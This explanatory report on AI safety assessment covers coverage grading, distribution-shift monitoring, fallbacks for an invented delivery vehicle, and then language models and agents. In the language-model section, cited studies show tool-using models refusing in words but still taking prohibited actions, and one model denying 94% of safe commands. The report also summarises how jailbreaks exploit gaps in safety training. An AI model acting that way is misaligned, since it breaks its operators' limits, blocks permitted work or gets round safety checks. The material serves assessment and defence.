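More tests can change the grade, although they don't make anyone safer. The grade includes "possibly high" because the old upper bound was 24%. At 13%, the company should expect about 0.7 critical injuries a year, which is a serious risk. The extra tests could therefore justify either removing those words or keeping them.

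Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is often the quickest response. Lohn gives the example of keeping autonomous vehicles in sunny, dry places. The limit works only if a dispatcher or the vehicle itself enforces it, which requires detecting when it is snowing.

### Retraining and retesting

Suppose the company films 6,000 snow scenes, 1,000 for each combination of light and place, and adds them to the training set. Every snow condition now exceeds the minimum of 500 examples. Snow also makes up 2.9% of the training data but only 0.2% of operation, so its grade changes from C4 to C1. In the evidence matrix, a missed pedestrian in snow drops from level 4 to level 1.

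Nobody has tested the retrained detector in snow, and the 10% miss rate was measured on the old one. The company should keep the old hazard grade until it has tested the retrained detector on snow scenes that were not in its training data.

The company also has to retest the other conditions, because Lohn warns that training for one kind of shift can worsen performance under another. If the miss rate fell from 10% to 1% in snow but rose from 0.01% to 0.03% in C1 conditions, the company should expect 180 fewer misses in snow and 180 more in C1. The rise would be easy to overlook in a small test, because even at the higher rate, 3,000 C1 tests have a 41% chance of showing no misses.

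In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, suggests setting a minimum performance for each of a defined set of situations and releasing an update only if it meets every minimum. The club admits that this protects common situations better than rare ones, and expects developers to argue from evidence that an update's benefits justify the remaining risk. If an update fails to install, the usual remedy is to return to the last working version. If the update was meant to fix a serious flaw, that version still has the flaw, so the system also needs a safe state it can stay in for a long time.

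When a model fails its tests, Hodge and colleagues expect developers to gather more data or redefine the requirements. A reviewer should look closely at any new requirement, because a company can pass a test its model failed by lowering the limit.

### Stopping when the detector raises an alarm

The vehicle's simplest fallback is to stop whenever its out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm. Suppose the company buys a better detector, which catches 90% of the 2,000 snow encounters and wrongly flags 5% of the other 998,000.

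Expected misses in snow = 2,000 × (1 − 0.9) × 10% = 20

Needless stops = 998,000 × 5% = 49,900

Share of alarms that are right = 1,800 / (1,800 + 49,900) ≈ 3.5%

Expected misses in snow fall from 200 to 20 only if the pedestrian detector still misses 10% of people in the 200 encounters that raise no alarm. If those encounters are mostly in light snow, the detector may do better. If both programs fail in the same scenes and the detector misses half of the people, 100 misses remain. The company can check this by measuring the miss rate separately for snow tests that raise no alarm. Only one snow test in ten raises no alarm, so 330 tests would provide about 33.

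The calculation also assumes that stopping is safe. With the earlier damage figures, a miss costs $5,000 on average and a sudden stop $200. Preventing 180 misses would save $900,000 a year, while 51,700 stops would cost about $10.3 million. The company would prevent about 0.45 critical injuries and cause about 52 marginal ones. To break even, it could make at most 4,500 stops in total. Since 1,800 of those would be in snow, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.27%.

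Not operating in snow disrupts service much less. If the company relies on weather forecasts and 10% of the snow encounters still happen because the snow wasn't forecast, it should again expect 20 misses. If it also cancels 4,000 encounters on days that turn out to be dry, it loses about 0.6% of its encounters and causes no sudden stops.

In a city where snow accounts for 20% of encounters, about 82% of the same detector's alarms would be right. But a vehicle that stopped at nearly every snow encounter would barely operate in snow, so the company would need a fallback, such as a remote driver, to keep deliveries moving.

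Snow also lasts for hours, so the vehicle does not have to react to a single image. It could wait to pull over until at least 10 of 20 images from different streets have triggered alarms. If alarms were independent, dry weather would meet this threshold about once in 100 million sets of 20 images, and snow would meet it almost every time. Images from one route share many features, so the real false-alarm rate would be higher. The rule would also react too slowly to a short-lived hazard such as smoke.

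### When no safe fallback exists

A delivery vehicle at walking pace can usually stop when it detects an unfamiliar input, but Lohn argues that detection is much less useful for systems that cannot stop. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, and has to swerve or stay on course whether or not its input is familiar. He makes the same point about military systems that have lost communications and cyber defences that act too quickly for people to intervene. Detection helps most in driver assistance, where a person is ready to take over, and its value falls as automation increases.

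Ferreira and colleagues add that handing control to a person can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. They also found that most studies of monitors do not investigate what the system should do after an alarm.

An alarm can still help determine which of a system's components to rely on. Lohn suggests that a system could switch from its camera to lidar or radar, although the benefit depends on how often this happens and how independent the sensors are. Ferreira and colleagues suggest backup sensors for when a sensor fails, but say that these sensors cannot handle familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes. That is too pessimistic for the delivery vehicle, which can avoid a collision by detecting that something is in its way.

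The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a design in which a learned model does the normal work, a simple conventional program provides a slower but always safe alternative, and a conventional switch chooses between them. Much of the safety argument then depends on software that engineers can verify. In another of the club's designs, several learned models vote, but models that share training data may make the same mistakes.

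If neither a safe stop nor an independent component is available, an alarm cannot replace tests. Lohn concludes that certifiers must then estimate how well the model performs on unfamiliar inputs.

### When to regrade

A grade applies to one model, one set of sensors and one pattern of use. When the company opens a new site, the operating shares change, and the site may have features that nobody listed as parameters. If the company replaces the camera, all 200,000 training images will have come from the old one. Strictly, "new camera" is a parameter value with no training examples, so every condition becomes C4 until tests show that the new images are close enough to the old ones. Retraining the model can also change the failure rate in every condition.

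Some changes happen without any decision by the company. Hodge and colleagues list cameras that start to produce blurred images, mountings that wear and vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. They recommend preparing an update strategy before deployment. It should set out how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and fix the problem.

A change in the inputs is a reason to check the grades, but it doesn't show that risk has risen. In the preprint *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) applied an income-prediction model from California to two other places whose average inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

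### Monitoring for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the error rate itself. Before deployment, the company calculates an upper confidence bound *U* on the error rate in its tests and chooses a tolerance ε. In operation, it updates a lower confidence bound *L*ₜ after each labelled encounter *t*, and raises an alarm when

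*L*ₜ > *U* + ε

If the true error rate never rises by more than ε, the probability that the test will ever raise an alarm is at most δ, a limit that the company chooses. An ordinary confidence bound does not guarantee this. A 90% bound checked once is wrong 10% of the time, but recalculating it after every encounter gives it many more chances to be wrong. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the false-alarm rate of such a bound quickly exceeded 10%. They use bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them.

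They tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits. Shifting the digits sideways or up and down was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In another experiment with photographs and three strengths of fog, only the thickest fog consistently caused a harmful drop in performance.

The test needs correct answers, although they can arrive late. For the vehicle, someone has to review recordings and look for people the detector missed. If τ is the highest acceptable miss rate and *r* the new one, an efficient test needs roughly

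*n* ≈ ln(1/δ) / [*r* ln(*r*/τ) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − τ))]

labelled encounters. Suppose the vehicle's overall miss rate doubles from 0.055% to 0.11%. With δ = 5%, the company needs about 14,000 labelled encounters to notice. If its staff label 1% of encounters, that takes 17 months.

In snow, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 70 labelled encounters, or about 100 if the company runs a separate test for each of the four levels and divides δ equally among them. The company should therefore label every snow encounter and use the coverage levels to decide where else labels are most useful.

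When conditions drift, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent change. If the miss rate doubled after one good year, the average would take another full year to rise by half. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and responding to the first one that raises an alarm. This version gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits how often false alarms occur on average instead of the chance of ever having one.

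### Monitoring with fewer labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add labels predicted by a second model. They calculate the error rate on a large set of inputs as if those labels were correct, then use a small set with true labels to remove the resulting bias:

estimate = η · *A* + (*B* − η · *C*)

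Here *A* is the error rate on the large set according to the predicted labels, *B* is the error rate on the small set according to the true labels, and *C* is the error rate on the small set according to the predicted labels. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on predictions.

They gradually added noise to photographs, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step, until the error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, while one that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. The gain is modest, and their default limit on the probability of a false alarm was 25%, which is loose for a safety monitor.

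Zhang and colleagues also ran the method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which needs no labels in operation, and it raised no alarm during the experiment. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), Nguyen, Shui and colleagues instead generate many variants of a model's last layer and measure how much the most different variant disagrees with the original. Their method raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high compared with familiar data. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change. Both methods, like others that look only at inputs, can miss concept shift.

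Cao combines the two kinds of evidence. A change in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but only the labels can raise an alarm. For the delivery company, labelling every encounter after a trigger would produce 14,000 labels in about five days instead of 17 months. A smaller amount of regular labelling continues, to catch changes that leave the inputs the same. However, a harmless shift can make the system request almost every label, so a rainy month could use up the labelling budget.

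Companies can also choose which encounters to label. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests labelling inputs where the model is most uncertain, since it often performs worst there. For the vehicle, this would overlook people whom the detector confidently mistakes for background. It would also exaggerate the overall miss rate unless the company corrected for how it chose the encounters. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) includes such a correction and reports accurate confidence intervals with substantially fewer labels.

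### Records for a reviewer

Many organisations may have no monitoring plan to show. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites a 2021 review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A reviewer of the delivery company should ask for:

- the parameters, cells and limits behind the coverage grades, with dates and reasons
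- each old grade beside the new one, with the model version, the sensors and the event that led to regrading
- the source and date of every exposure estimate
- test results for each condition before and after each update, with proof that the test scenes were not in the training data
- the number of correct alarms, missed alarms and needless stops, and any injuries that followed a stop
- the monitoring plan, including the tolerance, the false-alarm limit, the number of labels and the time they take to arrive
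- the name of the person who accepted each remaining risk, and the date when that acceptance ends

The reviewer should also ask how the company finds incidents that nobody reports. The Safety Critical Systems Club points out that an autonomous system can cause an accident without being damaged itself, and a near miss may cause no damage at all. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way will appear only in the recordings, so the company has to keep the recordings long enough to check them. If it deletes recordings after a week but labels them once a month, it can never check about three quarters of its encounters.

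## Grading language models and agents whose training data cannot be inspected

The delivery company could grade its pedestrian detector because it had all 200,000 training images and could count the ones that showed rain at night. Suppose the company now buys a language model, a program that learns from text to predict and write more text, and uses it as an assistant that answers customers and passes dispatchers' instructions to the vehicles. (The assistant and its numbers are invented.) The supplier trained the model on a huge mix of web pages, books and computer code, and keeps the details secret. The company has no examples to count, so it can't apply the tests for C1 to C4 directly.

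### Coverage by pretraining, safety training and tests

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. They then give it safety training, which uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace many failed refusals to the difference between these two data sets. In what they call mismatched generalization, a request is within the range of pretraining but outside that of safety training, so the model can carry it out but has not learned to refuse it. They distinguish this from competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to be safe.

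A single coverage grade is therefore ambiguous for a language model. The company also needs to know whether its tests cover a request, because if they don't, it has no evidence about the failure rate.

| Message to the assistant | Pretraining | Safety training | Company's tests | What the company can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks in English when a parcel will arrive | Good | Good | Good | The measured error rate is good evidence |
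| A customer asks in Welsh whether to pour water on a smoking battery | Good | Poor | Poor | A fluent answer that may lack the warnings the model gives in English |
| A dispatcher uses the company's own route codes | Poor | Poor | Good | More errors, but at a known rate |

The second message is the most worrying, because the answer's fluency gives no sign of a problem.

Wei and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Requests designed around the two kinds of failure got past the models' refusals more often than earlier methods did. This supports the explanation, but they could not see the safety training data. They inferred that some requests were missing from it, partly because the models failed to refuse them. An assessor who grades coverage as poor because a model failed cannot then use that grade to predict the same failures.

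Wei and colleagues also warn that the gap may widen as models get larger unless developers extend safety training to match. Later work mostly supports their account. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experimental evidence for mismatched generalization, and Liu and colleagues list inappropriate output under distribution shift as a continuing problem. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the account by distinguishing the domains of language that training covers, but notes that researchers still don't fully understand why particular safeguards fail.

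### Searching public text

Much of a model's training data probably comes from the public internet, so an assessor can estimate pretraining coverage by counting how often a task appears there or in an openly published training corpus. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared common and rare versions of the same task. One task was decoding a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly when the shift was 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced a fluent sentence with a different meaning.

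*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to programming. It uses five obscure languages that are 340 to more than 60,000 times rarer than Python on GitHub, a code-sharing site. On the same 80 problems, models reached 100% in mainstream languages but at most 11.2% in the obscure ones. Most failures in the less rare languages were logic errors, while most programs in the rarest languages were not valid code. Rarity is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the inventors of languages such as Brainfuck deliberately made them awkward to use.

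A count of public text leaves out private and machine-generated training data, as well as safety training, which developers rarely publish. A search for "smoking battery" will also miss a page about fumes from a power pack, so a low count may only mean that the assessor chose the wrong words.

### The probability of a text

If the model reveals its probabilities, an assessor can measure how predictable it finds a text. The usual measure for a text of *n* tokens is perplexity:

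perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ ∣ *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity suggests that the text resembles the training data, but repetitive text, such as one word repeated a thousand times, also has low perplexity.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that accuracy would depend on the probabilities of the task, the input and the correct answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

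| Task | What differed | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

Each task has a fixed rule, so a conventional program would do equally well in both columns. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the answer affected accuracy more than the probability of the input. For example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29, and 30 appears more often in text. Coverage levels describe only inputs, so they miss this effect. If the assistant summarises vehicle inspections and nearly all of them find no fault, a report of a cracked brake disc is a familiar kind of input with an unusual correct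 answer. The company should therefore test rare answers separately, especially since the answers that report a danger are often rare.

Training models to reason step by step has reduced this effect without removing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, but differences reappeared when the researchers made two of the tasks harder. On one task, o1 got 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens reasoning about the rare one. An assessor can therefore compare the length of a model's reasoning when accuracy is too high to show any difference, but this signal is unreliable because three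 of the five tasks showed almost no difference in length.

Frequency also explains only some errors. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that small open models tend to choose frequent tokens when they answer wrongly. Removing the part of a model's internal state associated with frequency restored the right answer in at most 5.4% of failures, compared with up to 2.1% for a random change of the same size.

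### Rewriting familiar tasks

An assessor can also change a familiar task and see whether the model still succeeds. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two such changes. The first is a small edit that changes the correct answer, after which a model that relies on memory may keep giving the old one. The second is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. A model that reasons should still answer correctly, while one that has memorised the wording may fail.

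In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the facts in whole documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, dates and numbers but the same structure and logic. For instance, a casualty total still had to equal the injured plus the dead.

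All nine models did worse on reasoning questions when the new facts changed the answer. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. The models rarely gave the answer from the real article, so most errors were not simple recall. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on both reasoning questions and questions whose answers appeared in the text, so the problem was not limited to reasoning.

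Familiarity can also hurt performance. Some questions asked for information that the document did not contain, and the correct response was to say so. One small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, scored 4.2 points higher on these questions when the names were invented, perhaps because it could no longer answer from memory. But a related model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, scored 5.5 points lower.

Such tests need careful preparation. Tighidet and colleagues used a language model to draft the material, but people had to correct almost half of the questions and answers, and the work took about 200 hours. The matched pairs make the results useful to an assessor. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) finds that six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are far from perfect at working out the consequences of imaginary premises. From those scores alone, an assessor cannot tell how much of the difficulty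 comes from the unfamiliar premises and how much from hard questions.

### Comparing tests with logged use

The company cannot see the training data, but it has its own test messages and can log the messages people send. It can therefore calculate a density ratio with the tests in place of the training data, by dividing each topic's share of user messages by its share of test messages.

| Topic | Share of logged messages | Share of tests | Ratio |
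|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel status | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Change of address | 15% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Dispatchers' instructions | 4% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Reports of an accident or fire | 1% | 0% | Undefined |

Suppose a company's assistant receives 100,000 messages a month, 1,000 of which report an accident or fire, and the company has never tested how it responds to those. The model's developer may have covered such messages well in training, but the company should treat them like C4 until it has measured the assistant's failure rate on them.

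Topics that nobody has listed can hide gaps, as with the unlit park. To find them, the company can train a classifier to tell logged messages from test messages. If *g*(*x*) is the estimated probability that message *x* came from the logs, and the classifier learned from *n*_L logged messages and *n*_T tests, then

*w*(*x*) = (*n*_T / *n*_L) · *g*(*x*) / (1 − *g*(*x*))

With equal numbers of each, a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9. Staff can then read the messages with the highest ratios and look for what they have in common. Logs contain no messages about services that the company has yet to launch, and they may contain private information that staff should not read.

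### Agents change their own exposure

An agent is a system that takes actions, such as editing a database or sending commands, and responds to the results. Unlike the pedestrian detector, an agent partly determines which situations it meets. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that this can happen even when the rules of the environment stay the same. For example, a wrong entry in a route database may produce error messages that the agent has never seen, and its attempt to fix them may make the situation even less familiar.

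The share of encounters in the earlier sum of failures, *Q*(*k*), therefore depends on the agent's way of choosing actions, or policy, π:

*F* = *N* · Σₖ *Q*_π(*k*) *r*(*k*)

Suppose an agent moves from a familiar situation to an unfamiliar one with probability *a* at each step, and returns with probability *b*. In the long run, it spends a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its steps in unfamiliar situations. If *a* is 1% and *b* is 20%, that share is about 4.8%. An update might halve *a* to 0.5% but also make the agent less likely to return to familiar situations, lowering *b* to 2%. The share would then rise to 20%.

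A test on recorded inputs would miss this, because the recordings contain only the situations the old agent reached. The company has to run the new agent in a simulation that responds to its actions, and re-estimate its exposure after every update.

Tests of an agent's text may also provide little evidence about its actions. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites studies in which models with access to tools refused a request in words but still took the prohibited action. Text replies and actions therefore need separate tests and separate failure rates.

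### The same command in different machine states

Taukoor and colleagues studied commands to industrial controllers, the computers that run factory machines. An operator might type "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command is safe if the light curtain, a protective beam around the machine, is clear. If something has interrupted the beam, a person may be within reach of the machine. A model that is given only the command has the same input in both cases, so any fixed answer is wrong in one of them. Guessing does no better on average, because a model that allows the command with probability *q* is right with probability *q* in the safe case and 1 − *q* in the unsafe one, for an average of one correct answer per pair.

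The researchers built 15 such pairs from three systems: a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. A model scored a point only if it answered both halves of a pair correctly.

| Model | Command only | With safety rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

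The three points scored without the machine state came from random variation between repeated answers. With the state, Llama still denied 94% of commands, so a model given the missing information did not necessarily use it.

Accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. In a set of 50 cases that included these pairs, Mistral 7B allowed every command when it saw only the text and was right 17 times, while Mistral Small denied every command and was right 33 times. Mistral Small scored higher only because 33 of the cases were unsafe. Programs that screen text for harmful content did not solve the problem. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on machine state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers labelled harmless.

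The test was small, and the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves. They supplied clean, current state values, so they did not test the effect of outdated sensor readings. Larger models might use the state better than these four did. Without the state, though, no model can do better than decline to decide, and the test did not offer that option.

The delivery company has the same problem with the instruction "resume driving". Suppose dispatchers send it 20,000 times a year, and one time in 1,000 somebody is kneeling beside the vehicle. An assistant that always obeys will be right 99.9% of the time and wrong in all 20 dangerous cases. The instruction will still get a good grade on every measure of how familiar its words are. As with the missing air temperature in the take-off example, the remedy is to add the hidden parameter, so that the company grades "resume driving, person beside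 the vehicle" as a separate condition. Conventional software can perform the final check that Taukoor and colleagues recommend, which reads the machine's state from a validated source and applies the safety rules before any command takes effect.

### Distance from the training data and catastrophe

In a conceptual analysis that reports no experiments, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a greater distance from the training data does not always mean a greater risk of catastrophe when the measure of distance is unspecified. They add that changes in rare but consequential cases may matter even when average performance is stable. For the assistant, a question about a parcel written in a rare dialect may be far from the training data and harmless, while acting on the familiar message "resume driving" can injure someone.

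The word "unspecified" limits the claim. For one system, one kind of harm and one defined measure of distance, failures may well increase with distance, as they often did in the image experiments. Sienicki and Sienicki also want assessors to check whether evidence from earlier tests is relevant to the planned use.

### An operational design domain for general models

Driving engineers can list weather, light and types of road, but a general language model accepts almost any text. Khlaaf argues that this makes its risks intractable to assess as a whole, and proposes defining an ODD for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and not "generic" vehicles. Her ODD has five categories:

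- the application, such as health or law
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses
- the vector, meaning the part of the system or interface through which a hazard arises
- protected characteristics, such as race, disability and language
- assets, such as data, money and equipment

Assessors go through the categories, look for hazards that arise from their interaction, and rate each hazard in a matrix based on MIL-STD-882E. In one example, a clinic uses a skin cancer classifier on a patient whose skin is not white, and the classifier was trained on data that did not properly represent some groups. Khlaaf rates the hazard as critical and probable. This is a coverage problem, and an assessor working through the protected characteristics would have a good chance of finding it.

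The proposal is useful to the delivery company because it does not require access to the training data. It also separates safety from alignment, developers' term for making a system follow human intentions and values. Khlaaf points out that a system can do what its designers intended and still cause harm, so good safety training cannot replace a risk assessment.

The five categories are too broad for coverage grading because, apart from language, few of them describe the input itself, such as its length, topic or format. Khlaaf encourages assessors to add categories, so the company could add these and the state of the vehicle. The company would also need a separate filter to enforce the limits, because a language model will attempt most requests whether or not they are in its ODD. The filter would send messages outside the ODD to a person, though it will misclassify some.

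Khlaaf's proposal does not cover estimating likelihood, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The company can estimate some likelihoods from its tests and logs, but only the developer knows what the safety training contained. The developer could help without releasing the data by reporting how many safety examples it used for each language and type of request. These counts would also show attackers where the gaps are, so the developer might share them only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.
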